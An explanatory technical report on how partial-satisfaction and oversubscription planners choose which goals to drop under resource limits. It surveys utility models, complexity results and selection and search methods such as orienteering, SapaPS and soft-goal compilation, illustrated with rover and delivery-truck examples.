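# How partial-satisfaction planners choose which goals to drop under resource limits

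## Planning when not every goal can be met

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence, the study of how to find a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting situation to a desired one. In classical planning, the desired situation is a list of goals, and a plan is valid only if it achieves all of them. In partial satisfaction planning, a valid plan may achieve only some of the goals, so the planner (the program that searches for the plan) has to choose which ones to drop.

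Space telescopes receive many more observation requests than they can carry out, and geologists select more rocks than a Mars rover can visit in one command cycle. Smith (2004) used such cases from NASA in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* to argue that planning software needed a way to choose among goals. *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, Do and Kambhampati, 2008) gives two reasons besides scarce time or energy for leaving a goal out. Goals can conflict, as when a truck carrying three packages has four addresses to serve, and an achievable goal may not be worth the resources needed to achieve it.

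A planner's list of goals can include photographs of rocks or a safety requirement, which is a condition the designer wants kept because breaking it does harm. The designer can write the safety requirement into the problem as a goal with a value attached or as a condition that every plan must meet. The planner can sacrifice the requirement only if it is written as a goal.

### The classical problem

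Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, give a compact statement of the classical problem in the notation known as STRIPS, after an early planning system. A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. Each action *a* has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can execute it, together with a list Add(*a*) of facts it makes true and a list Del(*a*) of facts it makes false. If state *s* contains all the preconditions, executing *a* produces the new state

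s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a),

which is the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. Every action has a cost *c*(*a*) of zero or more, and the cost *c*(*π*) of an action sequence *π* is the sum of the costs of its actions. The goal is a set of facts, and a sequence of actions solves the problem if all of those facts hold in the last state.

In Smith's rover example, the rover starts at location 0, and there are rocks at locations 1, 2 and 3. The scientists want an image and a sample of the first rock (Image1 and Sample1), an image of the second (Image2) and a sample of the third (Sample3). Driving from location 0 uses 4 units of energy to reach location 1 or 2, and 6 to reach location 3. Driving between 1 and 2 uses 2 units, between 1 and 3 uses 5, and between 2 and 3 uses 4. Taking an image uses 1 unit, and taking a sample uses 3. In STRIPS terms, the drive from 0 to 1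 has the precondition "rover at 0", adds "rover at 1" and deletes "rover at 0". Taking the first image requires "rover at 1", adds Image1 and deletes nothing.

To achieve all four goals with the least energy, the rover drives to location 1 for the image and the sample, then to location 2 for its image, and finally to location 3 for the last sample. This takes 18 units. If the battery holds only 8, no plan can achieve all four goals, so a planner that treats them as a single condition reports failure and stops. It does not return the plan that achieves two of the four, because under its definition of success that plan is no better than leaving the rover parked. Smith criticized the planners of his day for this.

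### Giving goals a value

Haddawy and Hanks (1998) had already criticised all-or-nothing goals in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*. In their example, someone is sent to the library for three books and finds that one is out on loan. The sensible thing is to bring back the other two, but a planner with an all-or-nothing goal ranks two books no higher than none. They argued that such a goal is a crude utility function (a function that assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is), with one high value for every outcome in which the goal holds and one low value for all the rest. Maximising the chance of reaching the goal is equivalent to maximising expected utility only for functions of this shape.

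In its simplest form, their replacement is a weighted sum:

U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + kₙUₙ + kᵣUᵣ

Here U₁ to Uₙ measure how fully the plan satisfies each of the *n* goals, and Uᵣ measures how well it does on resources such as fuel and time. The ratio of two goals' weights determines how much of one goal the agent will give up for more of the other.

Partial satisfaction planners mostly use a simpler version of this. A soft goal is a fact *g* with a positive utility *u*(*g*). A plan earns that utility if *g* is true at the end, but missing *g* doesn't make the plan invalid. Hard goals keep their classical meaning, so a plan whose final state lacks one of them is invalid. Keyder and Geffner's definition allows both kinds in one problem.

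When all the goals are soft, the null plan, which does nothing, is valid. Any other executable sequence of actions is also valid if it respects the cost limit, where there is one. The planner can therefore always return a valid plan, and the difficulty is finding a good one.

Smith gave the rover's four goals no utilities, so from here on this report assigns 3 to each image and 5 to each sample. With 8 units of energy and all four goals soft, the rover's best plan is to collect Image1 and Sample1, which uses all the energy and has a utility of 8. If Sample3 is hard, no valid plan exists, because driving to location 3 and taking the sample requires at least 9 units. The planner again reports failure, even though the rover could still achieve Image1 and Sample1. With 9 units, a valid plan exists, but Sample3 is the only goal it achieves. Because the planner cannot drop Sample3, it gives up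 Image1 and Sample1 and gets a utility of 5 instead of 8.

The example assumes that utility is additive, so a set of goals is worth the sum of its members' fixed utilities. Costs in the example are not additive. Image1 alone costs 5 units and Sample1 alone costs 7, but the two together cost 8 because one drive serves both. Haddawy and Hanks distinguish utility from cost with an example in which someone wants a truck at the depot by noon and also wants it clean, but the only road to the depot is muddy. The road may make it impossible to achieve both goals, but each can still be worth the same whether or not the other is met. The additive model fails when a goal's worth depends on which other goals are met. For example, a fuelled truck is of little use if nobody has loaded it. The literature on goal utility dependencies deals with such cases.

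### Two things to maximise

Once goals have utilities and actions have costs, there are two standard ways of combining them. van den Briel, Nigenda and colleagues (2004), in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning*, concentrated on net benefit. Write *u*(*π*) for the total utility of the goals that hold when plan *π* ends. The planner then looks for the plan that will

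maximise u(π) − c(π).

Smith described the other objective in words, as getting the most valuable set of goals out of limited time and resources. Domshlak and Mirkis (2015), in *Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search*, write it as a formula with a cost bound *b*:

maximise u(π) subject to c(π) ≤ b.

In their version a plan that exceeds the bound has a quality of minus infinity, so no amount of utility can make up for overspending. The bound is therefore a hard constraint, a condition that every valid plan must meet, even in a problem where every goal is soft. (Hard constraints can also govern the course of a plan, for instance by forbidding the rover ever to enter some area.)

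Terminology in this field is loose. Domshlak and Mirkis remark that authors apply "oversubscription planning" to several different problems. Behnke, Speck and colleagues, in *On Partial Satisfaction Planning with Total-Order HTNs*, treat partial satisfaction planning as the general term, with net-benefit planning and oversubscription planning as its two variants, and that is the clearest usage. Domshlak and Mirkis also place the two variants beside their classical relatives, according to whether cost and the value of the final state act as preferences or as constraints:

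| | Cost is a preference | Cost is a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Final value is a preference** | Net-benefit planning | Oversubscription planning |
| **Final value is a constraint** | Classical planning | Cost-bounded planning |

Classical planning insists on the goals and economises on cost. Oversubscription planning insists on the cost and does what it can about the goals.

For the rover, the figures for the sets of goals that matter most are these, with utility and energy counted one for one in the last column:

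| Goals achieved | Lowest cost | Utility | Utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (null plan) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image1 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Image2 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Sample1 | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Image1, Image2 | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Image1, Sample1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Sample3 | 9 | 5 | −4 |
| Sample1, Image2 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Image1, Sample1, Image2 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Image1, Sample1, Sample3 | 16 | 13 | −3 |
| All four | 18 | 16 | −2 |

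With a cost bound of 8 units, the planner keeps Image1 and Sample1, and at 11 it can add Image2. At 16, the best plan collects Sample3 but drops Image2 to save energy for the drive, even though Image2 was achievable with 11 units. A larger budget can therefore cause the planner to drop a goal it would otherwise have kept. At 18 units, the planner achieves every goal. It spends the last 7 units driving from location 2 to location 3 and collecting a sample worth 5, because unspent energy has no value in this objective. Leaving aside goals that contradict each other, an oversubscription planner drops a goal only when the budget is too small to achieve it along with the goals it keeps.

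A net-benefit planner would not use the same 7 units to collect Sample3, because extending the trip to location 3 costs more than the sample is worth. It would drop Sample3 even if the battery were ten times the size. But the net-benefit formula sets no upper limit on total cost. On these figures, it gives the 11-unit plan with both images and Sample1 the same score as the 8-unit plan, so if the battery holds only 8 units, someone has to add that limit separately.

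Benton and colleagues describe the difference between oversubscription and net-benefit planning as one of emphasis. In oversubscription planning the planner cannot achieve all the goals, while in net-benefit planning achieving them all may not be best even when it is possible. Katz and Mirkis point out in *In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning* that net benefit requires utility and cost to be comparable, whereas a cost bound does not. For example, subtracting units of energy from units of scientific value makes sense only if someone has decided how much scientific value a unit of energy is worth.

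In the rover example, the best plan depends on the exchange rate between energy and utility. If one unit of energy counts as one unit of utility, three options tie at a net benefit of zero: the null plan, the pair of goals at location 1, and that pair with Image2 added. At a rate of 0.9, the best plan is to achieve the three nearer goals, for a net benefit of 1.1. At 0.5, it is to achieve all four, for a net benefit of 7. At 1.1, every trip has a negative net benefit, so the best plan is to stay put. The rocks, the rover and the relative importance of the four goals are the same in every case, so whoever sets the exchange rate has a large say in which goals are dropped, perhaps without noticing.

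### How hard the choice is

Net-benefit planning and oversubscription planning are both PSPACE-complete in the worst case. This means they are as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Van den Briel and colleagues established this for net benefit, and Katz and Mirkis note that it follows for oversubscription planning from the difficulty of classical planning. Classical planning is also PSPACE-complete, so allowing a planner to drop goals does not put the problem in a harder class.

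The two objectives can differ in difficulty even on simple problems. Katz and Mirkis consider tasks with independent goals, where each goal has its own cost and no two share a step. Net benefit is then trivial to maximize by keeping every goal worth more than it costs. With a cost bound, the same case becomes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. That problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every instance in polynomial time), though the hardness is fairly mild, since a standard technique solves it in time that grows with the numerical size of the bound. Still, it arises even when goals are independent, and the rover's goals also interact because they share drives.

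Settling for a nearly optimal selection of goals does not always make the problem easier either. In *Inapproximability of STRIPS Planning*, Tan and Grastien (2026) study the task of achieving as many goals as possible. They find restricted classes of problem in which a planner can quickly determine whether all the goals are achievable together, but no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to come within a certain constant factor of the best possible number unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Practical planners therefore use heuristics, which are quick estimates of what a plan can still gain or what resources it must still use. Smith proposed choosing the goals before detailed planning starts, by treating the rover as a travelling salesman with limited fuel.

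## Choosing the goals before planning

A planner with *n* soft goals has 2ⁿ sets of goals to choose from, which is more than a million for 20 goals. It cannot work out the best plan for every set, so one approach is to use quick estimates of resource use to pick a set that should fit the budget, and then plan for that set as if every goal in it were hard. The main attraction is speed, because the second step is an ordinary planning problem that existing software can solve. In *Selecting goals in oversubscription planning using relaxed plans*, García-Olaya, de la Rosa and Borrajo (2021) describe the ability to use any off-the-shelf planner for this step as a key property of their method. The drawback is that the planner drops goals based on estimates, before it has a plan to check them against.

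### Greedy selection

The simplest rule is to take the goals in descending order of priority, keep each one that still fits within the remaining resources and discard the rest. Smith writes that most oversubscribed problems in practice were handled this way. He thinks it works reasonably well when the resources a goal needs do not depend on the order in which the planner achieves the goals. This is true of an Earth-observing satellite that turns quickly or cannot turn at all, since each photograph uses about the same resources whatever the satellite photographed before. A rover is different because the resources it needs to reach a rock depend on where it was last.

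Suppose a rover at location 0 has 8 units of energy. It can achieve Image1 along with either Sample1 or Image2, since each pair takes exactly 8 units. A planner that estimates each goal separately misses both pairs because it counts the drive from location 0 once per goal. It estimates 7 units for Sample1, 5 for Image1, 5 for Image2 and 9 for Sample3, which is out of reach. Any two of the first three add up to at least 10, so the rover appears able to achieve only one. The planner picks Sample1, which has the highest priority of the three, with a value of 5. The rover finishes with 1 unit left, which would have been enough to take an image of the rock it had just sampled.

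The same kind of estimate works if the rover is already at location 1 with 4 units left. According to Smith, Sample1 then takes 3 units, Image1 takes 1 and Image2 takes 3. The sums correctly identify the two pairs of goals the rover can achieve, which are Sample1 with Image1 and Image1 with Image2.

The greedy rule can also choose badly even with exact costs. Suppose Sample3 is worth 6 instead of 5 and the rover has 11 units. The rule selects Sample3 first, which uses 9 units. It can't add another goal, because even Image2, which adds the least, would bring the total to 12. The rover ends with a utility of 6, although the three nearer goals would have used 11 units and given a utility of 11. This happens because the rule ranks goals by value alone and never drops a high-ranked goal that uses too many units.

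### Smith's orienteering method

Smith's remedy begins with a planning graph, a layered chart of what could become true after one action, after two, and so on. A single sweep through the layers attaches a cost to everything in it. Facts that hold at the start cost nothing. An action costs its own price plus the costs of its preconditions,

cost(a) = c(a) + Σ cost(p), summed over the preconditions p of a,

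and a fact costs as much as the cheapest action that adds it. "Rover at 1" therefore costs 4, and Sample1 costs 4 + 3 = 7. The sweep is very fast, but it prices each goal as though it were the only one, which is where the misleading 7, 5 and 5 come from.

The next step is to find the facts that most affect these costs. For each goal, the procedure extracts a relaxed plan from the graph, meaning a plan that assumes actions never undo anything. It lists the facts that this plan would change, sets the cost of one of them to zero, rules out any facts that cannot be true at the same time, and repeats the sweep. The relaxed plan for Sample1 takes the rover to location 1. Setting the cost of being at location 1 to zero and ruling out location 0 lowers the estimate for Image1 from 5 to 1, for Image2 from 5 to 3 and for Sample3 from 9 to 8. If the cost of another goal changes by more than a set threshold,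 the procedure adds the fact to what Smith calls the basis set. In the rover example, the basis set consists of the rover's possible locations.

These facts define an orienteering problem, in which a salesman with a fixed tank of fuel drives between cities and tries to collect as much prize money as possible. Each location is a city, and each drive is a road labeled with the energy it uses. Each goal becomes an extra city next to the location where the rover can achieve it, and its prize is the goal's utility. The road to this extra city uses the energy needed to achieve the goal once the rover has arrived (3 for a sample, 1 for an image), and the road back uses none. With 8 units of fuel, the best tour goes to location 1 and collects both prizes there.

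Smith used beam search on the orienteering problem, extending many partial tours at once but keeping only a fixed number of the best at each stage. His program then passes the goals to a planner one at a time, in the order of the tour. The planner can reuse actions already in the plan but must not break anything that earlier goals rely on. It stops when the energy runs out or when it cannot achieve any of the remaining goals.

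A detailed planner is still necessary because the tour omits some interactions and constraints. Taking a sample and taking a close-up image both require the rover to deploy its arm. A plan can share that step, but the tour counts it twice. Steps can also interfere with each other, and some experiments need sunlight at a particular hour. The finished plan may therefore use more or fewer resources than estimated, and Smith suggests correcting the resource estimates for the roads and solving the orienteering problem again.

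The size of the map limits the method. If the camera uses a lot of energy to warm up but little to stay warm, doing all the imaging in one stretch saves energy, so the map needs two copies of every location, one with the camera on and one with it off. A second instrument of this kind doubles the number again. A low threshold adds more facts to the basis set and makes the map more accurate, but in the worst case the map grows as large as the original planning problem.

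Smith tested the method on simulated fields of 10, 25, 50 and 100 rocks, placed at random in a 50-by-50 square, with one to three experiments at each rock and values from 1 to 5. On the large fields, the rover had enough energy to visit about a tenth of the rocks. With a beam width of 25 (the number of partial tours kept at each stage), building and solving the hardest orienteering problems took 0.3 seconds. The plans earned on average 10% to 30% more than plans from greedy search, depending on how close together the goals were. Greedy search did reasonably well in rich fields and caught up as the rover had more energy. The choice of goals mattered most when they were far apart or when the rover had to pass through places with nothing to collect.

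Smith calls his implementation "very preliminary". It could not yet find the basis set by itself, so he had to specify that location was what mattered, and it could build maps from only one kind of fact. The test therefore supports the orienteering step on a problem already known to suit it, but does not show that the program could find the right facts in an unfamiliar problem. In an earlier paper, *Using the Relaxed Plan Heuristic to Select Goals in Oversubscription Planning Problems*, García-Olaya, de la Rosa and Borrajo object that someone has to set the threshold by hand for every new domain.

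### Adding goals one at a time

AltAltPS, one of the planners that van den Briel and colleagues built for net benefit, chooses its goals one at a time. It starts with the goal whose utility exceeds its estimated cost by the most, and extracts a relaxed plan for it. It then estimates the cost of adding each remaining goal by working out a relaxed plan for the enlarged set, reusing the actions it already has where it can. It adds the goal that raises the net benefit most, and repeats this until no goal raises it further. AltAltPS then searches backwards from the chosen goals for a real plan. Its developers found that its plans were comparable in quality to those of their integer-programming planner, and took a small fraction of the computation.

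Suppose one unit of energy counts as half a unit of utility. AltAltPS starts with Sample1, which has a net benefit of 1.5 (5 units of utility minus half of 7 units of energy). Adding Image1 takes one more unit of energy and raises the net benefit to 4. Adding Image2 raises it to 5.5, and adding Sample3 raises it to 7. The planner therefore chooses all four goals, which is the best choice at this exchange rate.

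At a rate of 0.9, however, every goal has a negative net benefit on its own. Even Sample1 comes to 5 − 6.3 = −1.3. AltAltPS needs a first goal with a positive net benefit, so it selects nothing. It never evaluates the three nearer goals together, which would share the drive and have a net benefit of 1.1.

Relaxed plans can also cause AltAltPS to err in the opposite direction. Actions in a relaxed plan never undo anything, so a rover that drives from location 0 to location 1 counts as being in both places. If the terrain let the rover enter location 1 or location 2 but never leave, AltAltPS could still select goals at both.

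Its successor, AltWlt, addresses both problems. It builds a set starting from each goal in turn, even if that goal alone yields a net loss, and keeps the best set. It also adds a penalty to the estimate when the actions needed for two goals conflict. With the exchange rate at 0.9, it can start from Sample1 despite the initial loss and then add both images. This takes longer, and according to García-Olaya and colleagues, a problem with *n* goals can require around *n*³ relaxed plans in the worst case.

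### Distances between goals

The method that García-Olaya and colleagues propose for problems with a cost bound needs only *n*² relaxed plans. It also uses a map, but one that connects goals instead of locations, so nobody has to decide which facts belong on it. The planner estimates the cost of reaching each goal from the starting state, and then the cost of reaching each goal from the state in which it has just achieved another. These are the figures for the rover:

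| Coming from | Image1 | Sample1 | Image2 | Sample3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Image1 | – | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Sample1 | 1 | – | 3 | 8 |
| Image2 | 3 | 5 | – | 7 |
| Sample3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | – |

A beam search then builds sets of goals. It starts with the most valuable single goals, adds another goal to each, and adds the distance between them to the estimated resource use. At each stage it keeps the sets with the highest utility, and it stops when it cannot extend any of them without exceeding the bound. With a bound of 8 units, the search finds the pair that separate estimates miss, because reaching Sample1 from the start takes 7 units and continuing to Image1 takes 1.

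Computing exact distances would require finding a lowest-cost plan for every entry in the table. García-Olaya and colleagues tried this with an optimal planner on 40 rover problems from a competition, and it could compute the distances for only 22. They therefore use the costs of relaxed plans, which are quick to find but often too low. Suppose the rover has to bring Sample1 back to location 0. The real cost is 11 units, including 4 for the return drive. A relaxed plan costs only 7 because the rover never stops being at location 0 in the simplified problem.

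If the estimates are too low, the selected goals may not fit the budget. The planner can run for as long as the method took to compute the distances, or for 10 seconds if that is longer. If it finds no plan in that time, the method removes the goal with the lowest utility and tries again. A goal can therefore be dropped because the planner ran out of time, even if there was enough energy for it.

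Removing the least valuable goal may also be the wrong choice. Suppose the rover has 15 units and the method has selected Image1, Sample1 and Sample3, which together actually cost 16. The method removes Image1, the least valuable of the three, and keeps two samples worth a total of 10. Removing Sample3 instead would have left room for both images and Sample1, worth a total of 11.

García-Olaya and colleagues tested the method on problems from six competition domains, with budgets of 25%, 50% and 75% of the cost of a plan they found for all the goals. They compared it with a greedy planner and with Keyder and Geffner's translation of soft goals into hard ones, which they adapted to the cost bound. A planner's score on each problem was the utility it achieved divided by the best utility any planner achieved, so the highest possible total is 304. The times are the total seconds each planner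 took to find its best plans for the problems in which all goals had equal utility.

| | Score at 25% | Score at 50% | Score at 75% | Time at 25% | Time at 50% | Time at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 148.8 | 199.4 | 227.7 | 706 | 1,209 | 1,405 |
| Selection by distances | 222.7 | 250.8 | 268.6 | 3,160 | 4,842 | 4,978 |
| Translation | 234.6 | 250.8 | 250.9 | 6,273 | 18,202 | 22,118 |

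The evidence for speed is stronger than the evidence for plan quality. Selection by distances was two to more than four times as fast as the translation, but it produced better plans overall only with the largest budget. On the rover problems with equal utilities and the smallest budget, it scored 15.2 out of 20, while the translation scored 20. The translation was also a weak baseline, because García-Olaya and colleagues knew of no freely available planner designed for a cost bound, and the planner they used had no heuristic that took the bound into account. In their 2021 article, they report that selection with relaxed plans outperformed state-of-the-art oversubscription planners in several competition domains.

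*Strategies to Improve Goal Selection in Satisficing Oversubscription Planning* (García Olaya, Riddle and Barley, 2025) addresses two weaknesses of the estimates. First, calculating all of them can take so long that the planner makes no effective selection, a serious fault in a method whose main advantage is speed. With 100 goals, the table requires 10,000 relaxed plans. Second, relaxed plans often underestimate the real cost, so the selected goals still exceed the budget. The paper studies computing each estimate only when it is needed and basing the estimates on real plans. In the experiments, using real plans led to a first plan with higher utility, but the advantage shrank when the planner had more time to refine its plan. Better estimates are therefore most useful when the planner needs an answer quickly.

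### Cutting down a finished plan

Sometimes the budget shrinks after the plan is finished. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, study how to shorten the existing plan instead of making a new one. The planner may delete actions but not add or reorder them. The remaining actions must still be executable and fit the new budget, and the planner looks for the qualifying plan with the highest utility. The paper's main example is spaceflight, where command sequences must meet strict safety standards and operators may prefer to skip a few tasks rather than upload an unverified sequence.

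The restriction can lower utility. The rover's 18-unit plan for all four goals passes through location 2. If the budget falls to 16 units, the best new plan skips that stop and has a utility of 13. Deletion can't produce this plan because the old one contains no direct drive from location 1 to location 3. Deleting only the image at location 2 leaves a 17-unit plan, so the rover must give up something else. The highest utility it can reach by deletion is 11, for instance by leaving out the last drive and Sample3.

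A shortened plan may also be less safe than the original. The rule protects an action from deletion only if a later action needs its effects or if the action contributes to a goal with positive utility. A precaution that meets neither condition only adds cost, so the planner can delete it. Operators who rely on the original safety check would have to confirm that it still covers the shorter plan.

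Del Toro and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given plan has a reduction with at least a certain utility. A proposed reduction is easy to check, so the problem is in NP. To show that it is also NP-hard, they start from the Subset Sum problem, which asks whether some of the integers x₁, …, xₙ add up to exactly *T*. For each integer xᵢ, they create an action that costs xᵢ and achieves a goal worth xᵢ. The budget and the required utility are both *T*. The total cost of any selection of actions equals its total utility, so a selection can stay within the budget and reach the required utility only if both totals are *T*. A fast method for reducing plans would therefore solve Subset Sum quickly. The problem is still no harder than oversubscription planning from scratch, which is PSPACE-complete, and is probably easier.

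They solve it in two ways. The first is to turn it into an oversubscription problem in which the planner goes through the old plan and applies or skips each action. The second is to write it as an integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities whose variables, here all 0 or 1, record which actions stay and which facts hold after each step.

The tests used 266 plans from 14 competition domains, with budgets set to 25%, 50% and 75% of each plan's cost and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. When the goals had different utilities, the integer program solved 246 problems at each budget, while the oversubscription planner solved 169 at 25%, 156 at 50% and 154 at 75%. A larger budget gives the planner more combinations of actions to consider but changes only one number in the integer program. On problems that both methods solved, the integer program was generally faster, except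 on the simplest ones at the smallest budget.

In an extended version of the paper, Del Toro and colleagues refine the integer program so that it tracks a fact only at the points where some action could change it. The refined program solved all 266 problems at every budget, including plans of up to 3,537 actions. Its median speed-up over a version that tracks every fact at every step was 6.3 times, with domain medians from 2.8 to 116.1 times. The researchers measured how many problems each method solves and how fast, but not how much utility is lost by keeping to the old plan. They also intend to combine reduction with goal selection. If the selected goals led to a plan that exceeded the budget, the planner could then cut that plan down to fit instead of removing the least valuable goal and starting again.

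## Dropping goals during the search for a plan

The cost of a goal depends on the plan that achieves it, so Benton and colleagues argue for choosing goals and actions together instead of selecting the goals first. They point out that selecting the goals is, in the worst case, as hard as the whole planning problem, and that selecting them from estimates gives no guarantee of an optimal plan. The selected goals may also be impossible to achieve together, which leaves the planner with no plan. The methods described below instead keep every soft goal open until the search for a plan ends, and all of them assume additive utility.

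Benton (2012), in *Partial Satisfaction Planning*, explains the idea with a truck that starts in city A with three packages. The goals are to have a package in each of four cities: B (worth 50), C (100), D (300) and E (100). The truck leaves a package in every city it reaches that lacks one. Driving costs 40 between A and B, 90 between A and C, 120 between A and E, 200 between C and D, and 50 between D and E. The map has other roads, but these five are enough to follow the search. The truck has enough packages for any three deliveries but not all four, so a planner that checked the goals in pairs would find no shortage, and it would fail if it then made all four compulsory.

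By Benton and colleagues' own figures, the truck gets a higher net benefit by driving to E and then to D than by following A–C–D–E, the route they name as the best plan. Driving to E and then to D costs 170 and earns 400, for a net benefit of 230. Their route makes three deliveries worth 500 in total at a cost of 340, for a net benefit of 160.

### Keeping the best plan so far

SapaPS, the planner that Benton and colleagues built, starts from the initial state and extends its plans one action at a time. It gives each state *s* the score

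f(s) = g(s) + h(s).

Here *g*(*s*) is the benefit so far, which is the utility gained since the start minus the cost of the actions that led to *s*, and *h*(*s*) is an optimistic estimate of how much more benefit a plan could gain from *s*. At each step, the planner extends the state with the highest score.

When all goals are soft, every state the search reaches is the end of a valid plan. SapaPS records the best plan so far and replaces it whenever the search reaches a state with a higher *g*. It discards any state whose score is no higher than the benefit of the recorded plan. Someone can interrupt the search at any moment and still get a plan, which is why Benton and colleagues call it an anytime search.

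In the truck example, the search first records the null plan, which has a benefit of 0. Driving to C earns 100 and costs 90, so *g* is 10. The best continuation goes on to D and E and earns another 400 for 250, so a perfect estimate *h* would be 150 and the score 160. Driving to E instead earns 100 and costs 120, so *g* is −20. Continuing to D earns another 300 for 50, so a perfect *h* would be 250 and the score 230. With perfect estimates, the search therefore follows the drive to E first, despite its initial loss. When it reaches D, it records the plan with a benefit of 230 and discards the branch through C, which can reach only 160.

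An estimate that is too high slows the search but does not make the resulting plan worse. If the planner ignored the cost of driving and estimated the further benefit from C at 400, that branch would score 410. It would stay in the queue until the planner had explored enough of it to rule it out.

Given enough time and memory, SapaPS finds an optimal plan if *h* is admissible, meaning that it never falls below the benefit still available. The search discards a branch only when its score is no higher than the benefit of the recorded plan, and because *h* is never too low, no plan on that branch can be better. The planner also compares every state it reaches with the recorded plan, so it can't miss a better one. When no branches remain, the recorded plan is therefore optimal. The search can also stop when the branch with the highest score has an *h* of zero, because that branch's current plan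 is then at least as good as any the search could still find.

The proof also has to show that the search ends. Every action has a positive cost, and the planner can safely cap *h* at the total utility of all the goals. A plan that costs more than twice that total has a negative score, so the search discards it in favor of the null plan, which leaves only finitely many plans to consider.

### When the estimate falls short

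SapaPS would need the best possible relaxed plan to guarantee that *h* is never too low, but finding that plan is NP-hard, so it uses one it can build quickly. It starts with a relaxed plan for all the goals and labels each action with the goals that depend on it. It then removes any single goals or pairs of goals that are worth less than the actions that only they depend on, along with those actions.

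At the start of the truck example, the relaxed plan drives from A to B, C and E, and from C to D, at a total cost of 450. The drive to C serves two goals because the truck passes through C on its way to D. The drive to E serves only the delivery there, which is worth 100, but it costs 120, so SapaPS removes the drive and the goal. The remaining goals are worth 450 and cost 330, which gives an estimated net benefit of 120. The best plan has a net benefit of 230 and includes the delivery to E.

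The mistake comes from using the cost of reaching E from A, when the truck can reach E from D for 50. SapaPS can recover because it makes a new estimate in every state, and once the truck is at D, the delivery to E is clearly worthwhile. A planner that used the same figures to fix its goals at the start would have excluded E permanently.

The search cannot correct a low estimate of the remaining benefit once it has discarded the branch. Suppose the truck has reached D through C, for a benefit of 110, and the planner still estimates the cost of reaching E at 120. It estimates no further gain and discards the branch, losing a delivery that would have added 50.

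A planner that tests goals only one at a time can also lose the best plan. After the truck drives to E, the relaxed plan for the other goals drives from E to D (50), from E back to A (120), and from A to B (40) and C (90). The deliveries to B and C each look worthwhile because each is worth 10 more than the last drive to it. The estimate is therefore 450 − 300 = 150, and subtracting the loss of 20 so far gives a score of 130. If the planner has already found the plan through C worth 160, it discards this branch because 130 is lower, even though the branch leads to a plan worth 230. SapaPS avoids this error by testing B and C as a pair. Together they require 250 of driving for a utility of 150, so it removes both, and the estimate rises to the correct 250.

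SapaPS also doubles *h* when deciding whether to discard a state, but not when choosing which state to extend next. In the last case the doubled estimate gives −20 + 300 = 280, so the branch would survive even without the test of pairs. Doubling does not change an estimate of zero. Benton also describes keeping some unpromising states at random, with a probability that rises as they come closer to the best plan. These measures reduce the risk of losing a good plan but do not restore the guarantee.

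YochanPS, an adaptation of SapaPS, received a distinguished performance award at the 2006 International Planning Competition. It ran out of memory on many of the larger problems.

### Paying to forgo a goal

Keyder and Geffner argue that soft goals require no special search algorithm or estimate. They translate a net-benefit problem into a classical one with action costs, and an ordinary planner then selects which goals to drop as it searches for the lowest-cost plan.

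For every soft goal *p*, the translation adds a compulsory goal *p*′, which records that the plan has dealt with *p*. The planner can achieve *p*′ through the action *collect*(*p*), which has zero cost but requires *p* to be true, or through *forgo*(*p*), which requires *p* to be false and has cost *u*(*p*), the utility of the missed goal. Both become available only after an action called *end*, which makes all the original actions unavailable. The planner therefore collects or forgoes goals only after the real plan is over, and it does so exactly once for each goal because either action deletes a condition that both require.

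Every plan *π* for the original problem thus has a counterpart *π*′ that adds *end* and one action for each soft goal. The cost of *π*′ is the cost of *π* plus the utility of the goals that *π* misses. If *U* is the total utility of all the soft goals, the missed goals are worth *U* − *u*(*π*), so

c(π′) = c(π) + U − u(π) = U − (u(π) − c(π)).

Because *U* is the same for every plan, the cheapest translated plan has the highest net benefit. In the truck example, *U* is 550:

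| Plan | Driving cost | Utility forgone | Cost after translation | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null plan | 0 | 550 | 550 | 0 |
| A–C–D–E | 340 | 50 | 390 | 160 |
| A–E–D | 170 | 150 | 320 | 230 |

After the translation, every goal is formally hard, but the planner can still drop any of the original soft goals by taking an action that carries a penalty. Making a goal hard therefore prevents the planner from dropping it only if the problem contains no such action.

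The same method covers penalties. If a designer wants to penalize a plan by 10 for ending in a state where two facts are both true, the translation instead gives the plan a reward of 10 for ending in a state where at least one is false.

Keyder and Geffner tested the translation on the 180 problems in the net-benefit track of the 2008 competition, with a 30-minute limit per problem. The three net-benefit planners in that track, Gamer, Mips-XXL and a version of HSP, had found optimal plans for 71, 55 and 49 of the original problems. On the translated problems, two classical versions of HSP solved 78 and 71, and the classical version of Mips-XXL solved 50. The classical version of Gamer could run on only three of the six domains, where it solved 47 problems, compared with 42 for the net-benefit version.

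The gain from 49 to 78 is partly due to the weakness of HSP's net-benefit version, which computed an optimal plan for roughly every possible subset of the soft goals. The classical versions also used a different search algorithm. Gamer and Mips-XXL, which did not plan for each subset separately, changed little. The translation does not in itself make the problems easier, but it lets planners benefit from progress in classical planning.

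The difference was much larger among planners that look for good plans without proving them optimal. In a test on 110 problems, the classical planner LAMA found the best plan, or tied for it, on 97 problems according to the article's table and 98 according to its text. Mips-XXL did so on 34, the most of any net-benefit planner, and YochanPS on 7. These counts do not show how much better LAMA's plans were.

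Benton and colleagues had found the opposite on problems from the 2006 competition, where YochanPS did better than a version of their planner that worked on translated problems. They attribute this to relaxed plans misleading the translated version. Facts never become false in a relaxed problem, so the estimate does not account for the fact that achieving a goal rules out forgoing it. Forgoing the goal then looks like a short route to the compulsory goal that replaces it in the translation.

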